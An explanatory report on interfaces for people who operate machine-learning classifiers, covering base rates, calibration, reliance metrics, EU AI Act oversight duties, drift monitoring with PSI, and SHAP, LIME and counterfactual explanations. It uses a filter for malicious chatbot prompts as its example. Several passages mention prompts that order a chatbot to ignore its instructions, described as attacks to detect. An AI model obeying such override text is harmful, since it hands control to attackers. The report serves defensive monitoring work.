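# Explanation and monitoring interfaces for people who run machine-learning classifiers without having built them

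## Who runs a deployed classifier, and what must they decide?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may label a message as spam or legitimate mail, a wind turbine's vibration reading as normal or faulty, or a document as relevant or irrelevant to a lawsuit. Machine-learning classifiers learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The larger ones contain so many learned numbers that nobody can read through the numbers and tell why an input was assigned to a particular class. Companies and public bodies run machine-learning classifiers daily in security monitoring, call screening, industrial maintenance and document review.

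Most people who run these models had no part in building them. They work through an interface that shows scores, alerts, charts of the past week, highlighted words beside a message and, in some products, the model's internal stages. An explanation interface gives a reason, or something that looks like one, for a single output or for the model's general behaviour. A monitoring interface shows how the model's inputs and behaviour change over time. Both are meant to help people decide when to follow the model and when to stop it.

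### The operator and the other people around a model

An operator uses or supervises a deployed model in daily work but did not build it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of the literature up to May 2022, lists five groups of people who want different things from an explanation. Operators are in the group Ma calls decision-makers, who want to make informed decisions with an appropriate degree of trust. Developers want to debug and improve the model. Business owners want to know what it can do and whether it complies with regulation. People whom the model affects want to contest a result or seek a remedy, and regulators want to audit the model for fairness, safety and privacy.

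The roles differ in what each person can see and do. A builder can retrain the model and has test data with known answers. An auditor usually has a sample of past cases and time to review them. The person being classified knows the facts of their own case better than anyone but rarely sees the interface. An operator has a queue, a few minutes for each item and no access to the training data. Operators are often experts in fields other than machine learning. A turbine engineer, for example, may know a great deal about bearings but nothing about neural networks.

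*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) describes DashAI, a program that lets people train and use a classifier through menus, without programming. Someone who does this has formally built the model but may understand it no better than an outsider. When reading a display, such a person is much closer to an operator than to a builder.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

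Most classifiers compute a score before assigning a class. According to Ma, the confidence that interfaces display is usually the probability the model gives its predicted class, on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. With two classes, it is simpler to follow the score for the class that people worry about. The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert or acts.

Take a support team at a software company with a customer chatbot. (The team and all its numbers are invented.) A filter reads every prompt, meaning every message that a user types to the chatbot, and flags the malicious ones, such as attempts to extract other customers' data. The chatbot receives 10,000 prompts a day and 1% of them are attacks. The filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. An ordinary day then looks like this:

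| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless prompt | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alerts are right, or about 32%. Many people expect a figure near 95%, because they confuse the share of attacks that raise an alert with the share of alerts that are attacks. The two come apart when attacks are rare, since 2% of a very large number of harmless prompts outweighs 95% of a small number of attacks. In general, if *p* is the share of attacks among all prompts (the base rate), *s* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, then

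share of alerts that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For the support team this is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), which gives the 32%. The share of alerts that are right changes with the base rate. In a week when 5% of prompts are attacks, the same filter produces 475 true and 190 false alerts a day, so 71% of alerts are right. In a week when 0.1% are attacks, fewer than 5% are right. An analyst who learned how far to trust alerts in the first week will trust them far too much in the second, even though the filter hasn't changed.

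Overall accuracy, which vendors like to quote, is little help here. The filter classifies 9,797 of 10,000 prompts correctly, or 98%, but a filter that never raised an alert would score 99%. Ma adds that live accuracy can differ from the advertised figure because developers usually estimate accuracy on a validation set (examples held back from training), and that the gap can widen after deployment through drift, a change in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct answers.

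An analyst who looks only at alerts will never see the five missed attacks in the table, because they are among the 9,707 prompts that raised no alert. If the team spot-checked 100 random unflagged prompts every day, it would find a missed attack only about once every nineteen days.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the filter is well calibrated, about 80% of the prompts with a score near 0.8 are attacks. An operator can then read the score as the probability of an attack and weigh it against other evidence.

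Many classifiers' scores can't be read as probabilities. The support team can roughly check theirs by taking many cases within a score range, such as everything above the threshold, and comparing their average score with the share of attacks among them. If the filter is calibrated, the two will be close. About 32% of the day's 293 alerts were attacks, so their scores should average about 0.32. If they average 0.9 instead, the scores are not usable as probabilities, and an analyst who reads 0.9 as "nine in ten" will expect nearly every alert to be an attack when only about one in three is. The scores may still rank the more likely attacks higher.

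A filter can also be well calibrated but rank prompts badly. Because 1% of this chatbot's prompts are attacks, a filter that gave every prompt a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated. It would also be useless, because it would not rank attacks above harmless prompts. Calibration also depends on the base rate, so scores fitted in a month with many attacks will overstate the danger in a month with few.

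### Three decisions

The most frequent decision is whether to act on a single alert. The analyst reads the prompt, then either accepts the alert and blocks the user or overrides it and lets the prompt through. The analyst bases this decision on the text of the prompt, the history of the account, the score if it is calibrated, and the knowledge that about two in three alerts are false.

Whether overriding the model helps depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can recognise, from random errors, which follow none. If all the errors were random, case-by-case judgement would add nothing, and the best policy would be to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the model. Overriding makes sense where the person can recognise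 a pattern or, one might add, knows something about the case that the model didn't have.

Analysts must also decide whether to change the threshold or escalate to someone who has the authority to change it. Suppose that at a higher threshold the support team's filter catches 85% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. Daily alerts fall from 293 to about 135, and 63% of them are correct. The analysts would surely prefer this. But the filter also misses ten more attacks a day while raising about 148 fewer false alarms, so the change is worth making only if a missed attack does the company less harm than about fifteen false alarms. Judging that requires counts over many cases, including unflagged ones, and an estimate of harm, so no explanation of a single alert can settle it. The analyst may have no authority to estimate the harm, which is a good reason to escalate the decision.

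The rarest decision is to ask for the model to be repaired or withdrawn. Suppose the filter gives higher scores to ordinary Portuguese questions than to English attacks. Moving the threshold will not help, because the ranking itself is wrong. The builder has to retrain the filter. Until then, the company must choose between keeping the faulty filter and running without one, which would let through the 95 attacks that the filter now stops each day. The operator's job is to notice the pattern and document it.

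People can easily mistake evidence for one of these decisions for evidence for another. An absurd false alarm is memorable and makes people want to switch the system off, but the filter produces 198 false alarms on a normal day, and some of them are bound to look absurd. A single override is therefore weak evidence for withdrawing the filter. The evidence is rather strong if people override it on forty Portuguese prompts in a week.

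### Faithfulness and plausibility

Operators often get an explanation along with the score. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it reflects what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing a person finds it, whether or not it is faithful.

If the filter flags a prompt in which a user orders the chatbot to disregard its instructions, and the display highlights those words, analysts will find the explanation plausible. But the message's length or an odd signature line at the bottom may have triggered the flag instead, in which case the explanation is unfaithful. Analysts can judge plausibility by looking at the display, but to judge faithfulness they have to test the model, for example by deleting the highlighted words and rescoring the prompt to see whether its score falls.

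When a model is too complex to display, designers often fit a simpler model that approximates it and explain that one instead. Ma warns that the faithfulness of such approximations needs attention. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that an explanation may oversimplify or misrepresent the decision behind it. They also note that an explanation's correctness is separate from the prediction's, so a correct alert can come with a wrong explanation, and vice versa.

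The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on the decision. If the alert is right and the analyst blocks the attacker, a wrong highlight does no immediate harm, but the team will point the builder to the wrong cause when it asks for a repair. An implausible explanation can be valuable if it is faithful. If the display truthfully highlighted the signature line, an analyst would see that the filter had learned something silly, whereas a display that favours sensible-looking words would hide this.

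### Automation bias and how experiments measure reliance

Automation bias is the human tendency to over-rely on an automated system's output. The act it leads to, accepting a model's output when it is wrong, is called overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues, following older work on automation, similarly distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person can follow a bank adviser without trusting him, because doing so still seems the best choice available. Questionnaires about trust therefore cannot show what people do with a model's output.

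Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and one's own judgement when the model is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that both parts must hold at the same time. Counting how often an analyst agrees with the model does not show appropriate reliance, because an analyst who confirms all 293 alerts agrees with the filter every time and is wrong 198 times.

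Researchers long measured this by counting how often people ended up following correct advice and how often they ended up rejecting incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that such counts mix up two things. A person who follows correct advice may have weighed it well, or may simply have held the same opinion already. To tell these apart, they have each participant answer alone, then show the model's advice, then let the participant revise. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the person and the model agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out, because nobody can tell from them whom the person relied on. The other four yield two measures:

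- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the model was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person's first answer was right and the model was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst takes such a test. On 40 prompts the analyst starts out wrong while the filter is right, and corrects 30 of them, so RAIR is 75%. On 20 others the analyst starts out right while the filter is wrong, and keeps the right answer on 8, so RSR is 40%. The filter has improved this analyst's results overall, with 30 answers gained and 12 lost. But the analyst gave up 12 of 20 correct answers after seeing the filter's, which should worry anyone who wants a human check on the filter. Neither figure means much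 alone, because an analyst who always followed the filter would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues also use a much stricter standard, by which reliance is appropriate only if the person and model together perform better than either does alone. A person can improve a good deal with a model's help and still not meet this standard, if the model alone would have done even better.

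Researchers have only partly adopted the two measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 report RAIR and 9 report RSR, while about as many still use the older counts. Results under the two approaches are not directly comparable, because if a person and a model are both wrong at first and the person sticks with the answer, the older method counts this as overreliance, while the newer measures leave it out. A larger worry is that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) rather than operators. About half of the studies list this sort of limitation.

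The measures are also better suited to a laboratory than a workplace. The support team's analysts see the alert first, so they have no independent first answer to compare with their final one. They see only alerts, so they never judge what the filter misses. The measures also need enough errors to count. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with 86% accuracy, and gave each participant 16 reviews. A random selection would have given each participant about two wrong pieces of advice, so they chose reviews to make half the advice wrong. A workplace could do something similar by mixing old prompts with known answers into the queue and asking analysts to judge them before the alert appears, though this would take up analysts' time.

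### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turns parts of this into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's term "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, according to a list of definitions from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The provider develops the system or puts its name on it. In the definition that the German technical association VDE quotes, the deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority. In the Act, the analyst at the screen is a natural person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight.

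The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to the deployer. They must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, including its metrics, the known circumstances that may affect it and, where applicable, information for interpreting the output. These demands are sensible, but the provider may not be able to state what share of alerts will be right, because that share depends on the deployer's own base rate, which the provider may not know. The support team in the example would therefore have to work out its 32% for itself.

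Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
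- intervene or halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Paragraph 5, as it read before an amendment of July 2026, also requires them to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

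Overriding a case and withdrawing a system thus both have a legal basis. Changing a threshold is not among the abilities listed in Article 14. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so a team's freedom to change the threshold presumably depends on those instructions.

The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but Article 14 sets no test of whether they catch errors. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act's focus on providers and argues that the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The point about context seems right, because a single analyst on an eight-hour shift would have less than two minutes for each of the 293 alerts, and a warning from the provider would not change that.

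None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union), postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products under EU product legislation, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of such products. Both dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

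The areas named in the article do not include filtering chatbot prompts, so the support team may well fall outside the high-risk rules. A company that ranks job applicants with a classifier is probably covered. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission, in its draft guidance, looks at the system's actual influence on the decision, so having a recruiter sign off on every result will not necessarily keep the system out of the high-risk class.

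## What should a monitoring screen show?

A company monitoring a classifier first needs to know what can go wrong with it. The filter in front of the support team's chatbot will give the same input the same score until its builder retrains it, but users' prompts change over time, and the systems that supply the filter's data break or change.

### What goes wrong after deployment

The most common fault is a broken data feed. Suppose the filter uses the age of the user's account as an input, and a change in the customer database leaves that field empty. The filter still scores every prompt and shows no error message, but the scores get worse. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups at six organisations with people who build and maintain models. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure and came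 up in six of the seven groups. One participant investigated a drop in the number of predictions and found that a feature was arriving empty from another system. Another team took some months to notice that a filtering step in its own data processing had thrown out a quarter of its data.

The meaning of a field can also change while its values keep arriving. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scoring, where a model treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up every potential customer for marketing, each of them gains an enquiry and appears riskier, although their actual risk hasn't changed.

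Sometimes the data are sound but the inputs have changed, which engineers call data drift. For example, if the company starts selling in Brazil, Portuguese prompts might rise from 2% of the total to 20%, and the filter may or may not classify them accurately.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose the company connects its chatbot to the order database. A request to list the last ten orders used to be harmless, because the chatbot had no access to orders. The same request may now be an attempt to get other customers' data, so the correct answer for it has changed.

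Finally, the base rate, meaning the share of prompts that are attacks, can shift. If attacks become rarer, a smaller share of alerts will be right, even if the filter hasn't changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's predictions, which is not quite the same as a shift in the base rate. An operator can see that the filter flags more prompts than last month, but can't tell from this whether attacks or false alarms have increased.

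### Why correct answers arrive late or never

Operators can notice any of these problems directly by comparing the model's output with the correct answers, which engineers call labels. In credit scoring, those answers take a long time to arrive. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender that accepts 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%. The lender has to wait 12 months to see whether about five of them default, and even eight defaults could easily happen by chance.

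Other labels never arrive, because acting on the prediction prevents the team from seeing the outcome. When the support team blocks a user, it doesn't find out what the user would have done next. Some teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups get around this by having the model score a small share of cases that nobody acts on. Others said that regulation or business risk ruled this out. The support team would have to let suspected attackers through on purpose, which would be hard to defend. An attack that the filter misses produces a label only if somebody later notices the damage.

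Most screens show proxies for accuracy. According to the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues, monitoring tools track shifts in the inputs and predictions because the labels needed to measure accuracy are often unavailable.

### The population stability index

du Pisanie and colleagues call the population stability index (PSI) "something of an industry standard" in credit scoring. It compares how a feature is spread now with how it was spread in a reference period, usually the period that supplied the training data. The analyst divides the feature into bands and writes *q* for a band's share of cases in the reference period and *p* for its share now. Then

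PSI = sum over all bands of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the support team's screen applies this to the length of prompts (the numbers are again invented):

| Length | Reference share *q* | Share this week *p* | *p* − *q* | ln(*p*/*q*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
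| Long | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The PSI is 0.102 + 0.139, or about 0.24. If a band shrinks, both factors are negative, so the product is still positive and a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another.

A value of 0.24 is alarming by one published threshold but not by another. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as a significant change. The rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues describe sets the threshold at 0.25. They concede that such rules are hard to justify statistically, but significance tests pick up differences too small to matter when samples are large. With 10,000 prompts a day, a shift of a percentage point or two would often be statistically significant.

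In small samples, random variation can set off false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, by drawing each day's cases at random from the reference data. With ten bands and an alarm line of 0.2, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days at 50 cases a day, on 29 days at 100 cases, on about 12 at 150 and on fewer than two at 200. Part of the reason is that, even when nothing has changed, a ten-band PSI averages roughly 9 divided by the number of cases, or 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. Monitoring many features every day makes false alarms more likely.

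Singh used a single dataset and reports that a stricter threshold for three other detectors substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it. The PSI result is large enough that it probably holds anyway. The support team has plenty of prompts overall, but a separate PSI chart for Portuguese prompts could be red most of the time if only 100 of them came in each day.

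### A false alarm and a silent failure

Suppose the long prompts in the table come from a new web form that adds order details to each question, and the filter's error rates stay the same. The PSI is 0.24, so the screen shows an alarm under the 0.2 rule even though nothing needs repair.

Suppose that prompt lengths return to normal and attackers discover a new wording. The filter catches 40 of the day's 100 attacks instead of 95, so missed attacks rise from 5 to 60. Even if every attacker also switched from long prompts to short ones, only 1% of prompts would change bands, and the PSI would be about 0.0007. Applying the index to the filter's output would hardly help, because the share of prompts flagged falls from 2.93% to 2.38%, for a PSI of about 0.001. The team would see 238 alerts a day instead of 293 and might well conclude that there were fewer attacks that week.

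The PSI measures how most of the traffic is distributed, so it barely registers a change within a class that makes up 1% of it. Averages can hide changes too. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that if one feature shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the average predicted risk may not change.

Better statistics can reduce false alarms. Only some shifts make a model worse, so *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement among predictive models to decide when to raise an alarm. The paper reports few false alarms under harmless shifts, and tests the method on a standard benchmark and a large hospital dataset. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025) adapts statistical process control, which factories use to tell when a measurement has left its normal range. Its evidence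 comes from simulations.

But no method that works without labels can detect pure concept drift. When the company connects the chatbot to its order database, users may keep sending the same mix of requests. The prompts and scores then stay the same and only the correct labels change, so a statistic computed from prompts and scores won't show the drift.

### What the reviews and practitioner studies found

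*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from "gray" literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production. Many sources deal with drift in inputs or predictions, but only two monitor concept drift.

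Fifteen of the 94 sources report problems with thresholds and the quality of alerts. Badly set thresholds lead to alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many false or trivial alarms stop responding to them. Fifteen sources report late or missing labels, and nine report that seasonal variation and noise look like drift. These counts don't reliably show how common each problem is at work, especially since 39 of the sources are tool websites.

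*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people, 63 recruited through social media and direct messages and 28 through Prolific, a site that pays participants. Only 34% of them, or about 31 people, answered the open question about the challenges of monitoring. Of the challenges they reported, 40% concerned extra work and cost, including alert fatigue from false alarms, and 31% concerned setting up monitors, including choosing thresholds. One respondent complained of "noisy alerts" and of dashboards that could overwhelm users.

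The category that included missing labels made up only 8%, which is surprising given how often the literature mentions them. Perhaps many respondents mostly watch response times and server load, which need no labels. About 31 answers are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

Participants in the focus groups explained better why drift signals are unreliable. One said of the metrics, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." Teams could easily see that a distribution had moved, but had to ask business analysts whether the cause was a holiday, a sales campaign or a fault. One team reduced its false alarms by reacting only when several signals moved together, such as when empty values rose and predictions shifted. That seems sensible for broken feeds, but it wouldn't help with the new attack wording, which barely moves any of the signals.

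Most of the people in the focus groups and the survey were engineers, software developers or data scientists. The 37 focus-group participants were 17 data scientists, 15 machine-learning engineers, 3 platform engineers and 2 business stakeholders, so none took part as an operator. In the survey, 58% of respondents were machine-learning engineers, software developers or DevOps engineers (who keep software running), and another 13% were data scientists. The survey had no category for operators. The practitioner studies covered by the 2026 review include interviews with 126 people and surveys of 720. The interviewees included domain experts, some of whom may have been operators, but the review gives no head count by role.

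Operators appear in these accounts as a source of information for the engineers. One participant, whose team hears from other staff when the model's output looks odd, said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". Nobody asked those colleagues what they would like to see on a screen. Their alert fatigue may well be worse than the engineers', because a support analyst already gets 198 false alarms a day from the filter itself. An engineer who gets a drift alarm can at least investigate the data, but the analyst has no way to check it.

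### Tracking feature attributions

Some tools also monitor feature attributions, which measure how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. Many compute them with a method called SHAP. A weekly chart of average attributions can help show which shifts are important. If prompt length has almost no influence on the filter's scores, an alarm about prompt length can probably wait. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes tracking the distribution of attributions when there are no labels to check predictions against. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that changes in attributions can identify the cause of drift and guide repairs more effectively than prediction errors alone. However, that work concerns supply-chain forecasts, and the claim comes from the system's developers.

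*CredWise* (2026), a study of a credit-risk model, shows that the two kinds of chart can diverge. The PSI of one input, the share of available credit that borrowers were using, reached 0.33 in 2018, well above either alarm line. Yet the ranking of features by average attribution hardly changed between 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996. This stable ranking doesn't show that the drift was harmless, because the PSI compares 2018 with the training period, while the attribution figure compares 2018 with 2017. A change that happened before 2017 would therefore appear only in the PSI. A ranking can also stay the same while the sizes of the attributions change. *CredWise* warns that the PSI alone does not prove that a model has got worse, and that stable rankings don't guarantee stability in future.

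Averages of case-by-case attributions can also miss how features depend on each other and interact across the whole population, according to *FMMO* (2026). *FMMO* therefore adds a simpler model that approximates the original model's predictions overall.

The more basic limitation is that a fixed model's attributions depend only on the model and its inputs. If the same prompts keep arriving, the attributions stay the same whether or not the answers are still correct. Attribution charts can therefore show a builder where to look for a fault, but not how often the filter is wrong, which an operator would have to learn some other way.

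### A drift chart, an error rate or an instruction?

A drift chart is easy to produce, can update every day and needs no labels. It can reveal a broken feed, but a message such as "account age missing from all prompts since 09:40" does so more clearly. A PSI of 0.24 is nearly useless to an analyst judging an alert, because it doesn't show whether the next alert is less likely to be right. Du Pisanie and colleagues also note that such measures can't distinguish a real change in the population from a change in how a feature is measured. Someone has to investigate which of these happened, usually someone other than the analyst.

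The analyst can answer their question more directly with an error rate from audited samples. Suppose an experienced colleague checks 100 randomly chosen alerts each week. Normally about 32 will be attacks, give or take nine through sampling error. After the attackers change their wording, only about 17 will be. This is a clear warning, but the number would fall almost as far, to about 19, if the filter worked as before and attacks became half as common.

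To tell the two apart, the team must also check prompts that raised no alert. If the team checks 100 of these a day, it will normally find a missed attack about once in nineteen days. With the new wording, it would find about three in a five-day week. At thirty seconds each, the checks take fifty minutes a day, which is a lot for a small team, but without them the team might not know that 60 attacks a day are getting through.

 

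A filter can miss many attacks even when an audit finds none. If the team checks 500 unflagged prompts in a week and finds no attacks, as many as 0.6% of unflagged prompts could still be attacks, or about 58 a day. The screen should therefore show how many cases the reviewers checked, and when, next to the measured rate. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues also recommend checking samples of both flagged and unflagged cases, with priority for uncertain and high-risk ones. Prioritizing those cases finds more errors for the same effort, but the team then needs to correct for how it chose the cases before using the sample to estimate the filter's overall error rate.

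A plain instruction saves the operator from having to interpret anything, if the rule behind it is good. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a system that retrains the model only if a detector has flagged drift, there are enough labels to retrain safely, and accuracy has fallen past a set limit. If there is drift but labels are scarce or accuracy has held up, the system raises an alert and monitors the model more closely. It also raises an alert if accuracy has slipped with no drift flagged. Under this rule, the new web form would lead to an alert but no retraining. The new attack wording is harder for this rule to catch, because overall accuracy falls only from 98.0% to 97.4%. The support team would need to apply the rule to the share of attacks caught, which it can estimate only from audits.

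Instructions can also be wrong. A participant in the focus groups described a model that retrained on data from a temporary event and then performed worse once the event was over. An operator who sees only "retraining recommended" has no way to question it. Retraining is also the builder's job, so operators instead need instructions about what to check and whom to tell.

The 2026 review found only two user studies among its 78 tools and methods, so which display helps operators most is still open to argument. The strongest case is for putting the audited error rate at the top of the screen, with an instruction beneath it and the drift charts on a separate page for the builder. In the week of the new attack wording, the support team's screen might read: "Of 100 alerts checked, 17 were attacks (usually about 32). Of 500 unflagged prompts checked, 3 were attacks (usually 0 or 1). The filter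 is probably missing a new kind of attack. Send the three examples to the builder today, and check more unflagged prompts until you get a reply."

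## What do case-by-case explanations say and leave out?

The support team knows from its audits that about two in three alerts are false, but an analyst still has to judge the alert on the screen. Many products therefore show an explanation of that case beside the score. It may be a bar chart of features, a sentence about what would have changed the result, a curve, or a few similar past cases. Each kind has an explanatory scope, which is the set of conclusions it can support. The display rarely states this scope, so people can draw conclusions outside it without noticing.

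Suppose the open alert concerns a prompt that tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions (feature A) and comes from an account created that day (feature B). For simplicity, suppose the filter uses only these two features. It scores a prompt 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.70 with both. It raises an alert when the score is above 0.40.

### Feature attribution: SHAP and LIME

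*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the method behind many of the attribution charts in monitoring tools. For a single prediction, SHAP starts from a base value, which is the score to expect before knowing any of the features. It then divides the difference between the base value and the actual score among the features. Here the base value is 0.10 and the score is 0.70, so SHAP divides 0.60.

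The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint profit among players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score rises with each, and averages the rises over every possible order. Two features have only two orders:

| Order | Rise when A is added | Rise when B is added |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
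| B, then A | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

For any number of features *n*, the share of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are known and |*S*| is how many features *S* contains. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always 1/2, which gives A a share of ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.35.

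Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions. The base value and the shares must add up to the actual score. A feature that is missing from the case must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its share must not fall. These conditions are sensible, but none requires a feature's share to equal the drop in the score when someone removes that feature.

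The analyst can conclude from the chart that the order to disregard instructions accounts for more of the rise above the base value than the new account does. Without those words, the score would fall by 0.50, to 0.20, although the chart attributes only 0.35 to them. Alone, the order adds 0.20 and the new account adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when the two occur together, and SHAP gives half of it to each feature instead of showing the interaction as a separate bar.

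A filter in which the two features don't interact can produce the same chart. If A alone gave 0.45, B alone 0.35 and both 0.70, the shares would again be 0.35 and 0.25. But the same prompt from an old account would score 0.45 and still raise an alert, whereas the support team's filter gives it 0.30 and lets it through. If either feature alone were enough for a score of 0.70, each would get a share of 0.30, although removing only one of them would not change the score.

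A large share also doesn't prove that a feature causes the outcome in the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods become causal only under assumptions that rarely hold. A long bar for the new account shows how this filter arrived at its score, but not that this customer, or new customers in general, are more dangerous.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which also produces bars but calculates them differently. LIME makes many altered copies of the prompt, for instance by deleting words, and has the filter score each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the model's coefficients become the bars. An analyst can see from them which features move the score for similar prompts, but not how the filter treats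 very different ones.

LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run on the same prompt may give somewhat different bars. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this and other steps make the result uncertain. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, so its bars, unlike SHAP's, may not add up to the score.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the open alert, it might read: "From an account older than a week, this prompt would not have raised an alert." The score would have been 0.30, too low to trigger one. In lending, applicants can use such an explanation to find out what to change, while in security it shows the analyst that an attacker who waits a week will get through.

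The sentence doesn't show which feature mattered most. It mentions only the age of the account, although the order to disregard instructions has the larger share, and deleting that order would also have cancelled the alert. The sentence also leaves out the choices behind it. The program displays whichever change it treats as smallest, so someone had to decide how a week of account age compares with a line of text. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) notes that counterfactuals also depend on choices about which changes are feasible and how features relate to each other.

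### Curves that vary one feature

Some tools take a single case, vary one feature across its range, hold the others fixed and plot the score. This plot is called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For the open alert, the curve for account age would start at 0.70 on the first day and end at 0.30 for an old account. The curve shows the analyst which way the score would move if only this feature changed.

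A feature can have the steepest curve without being the most important. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive a feature's SHAP share as its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If a filter added 0.001 to the score for every character, the curve for length would climb steadily for every prompt. But in a prompt of exactly average length, the share of length would be zero, because length did nothing to set that prompt apart from the average one.

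The curve also does not hold for other prompts. For a prompt from a new account that contains no order to disregard instructions, the curve for account age falls only from 0.20 to 0.10. Some points on a curve may describe impossible cases, such as an account opened today with three years of purchases.

### Similar past cases

An interface can also show the analyst earlier prompts that resemble the current one and how the filter or the team handled them. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparables XAI* that this relies on similar inputs having similar outcomes, and that people struggle to apply an example that differs from the current case in many features at once.

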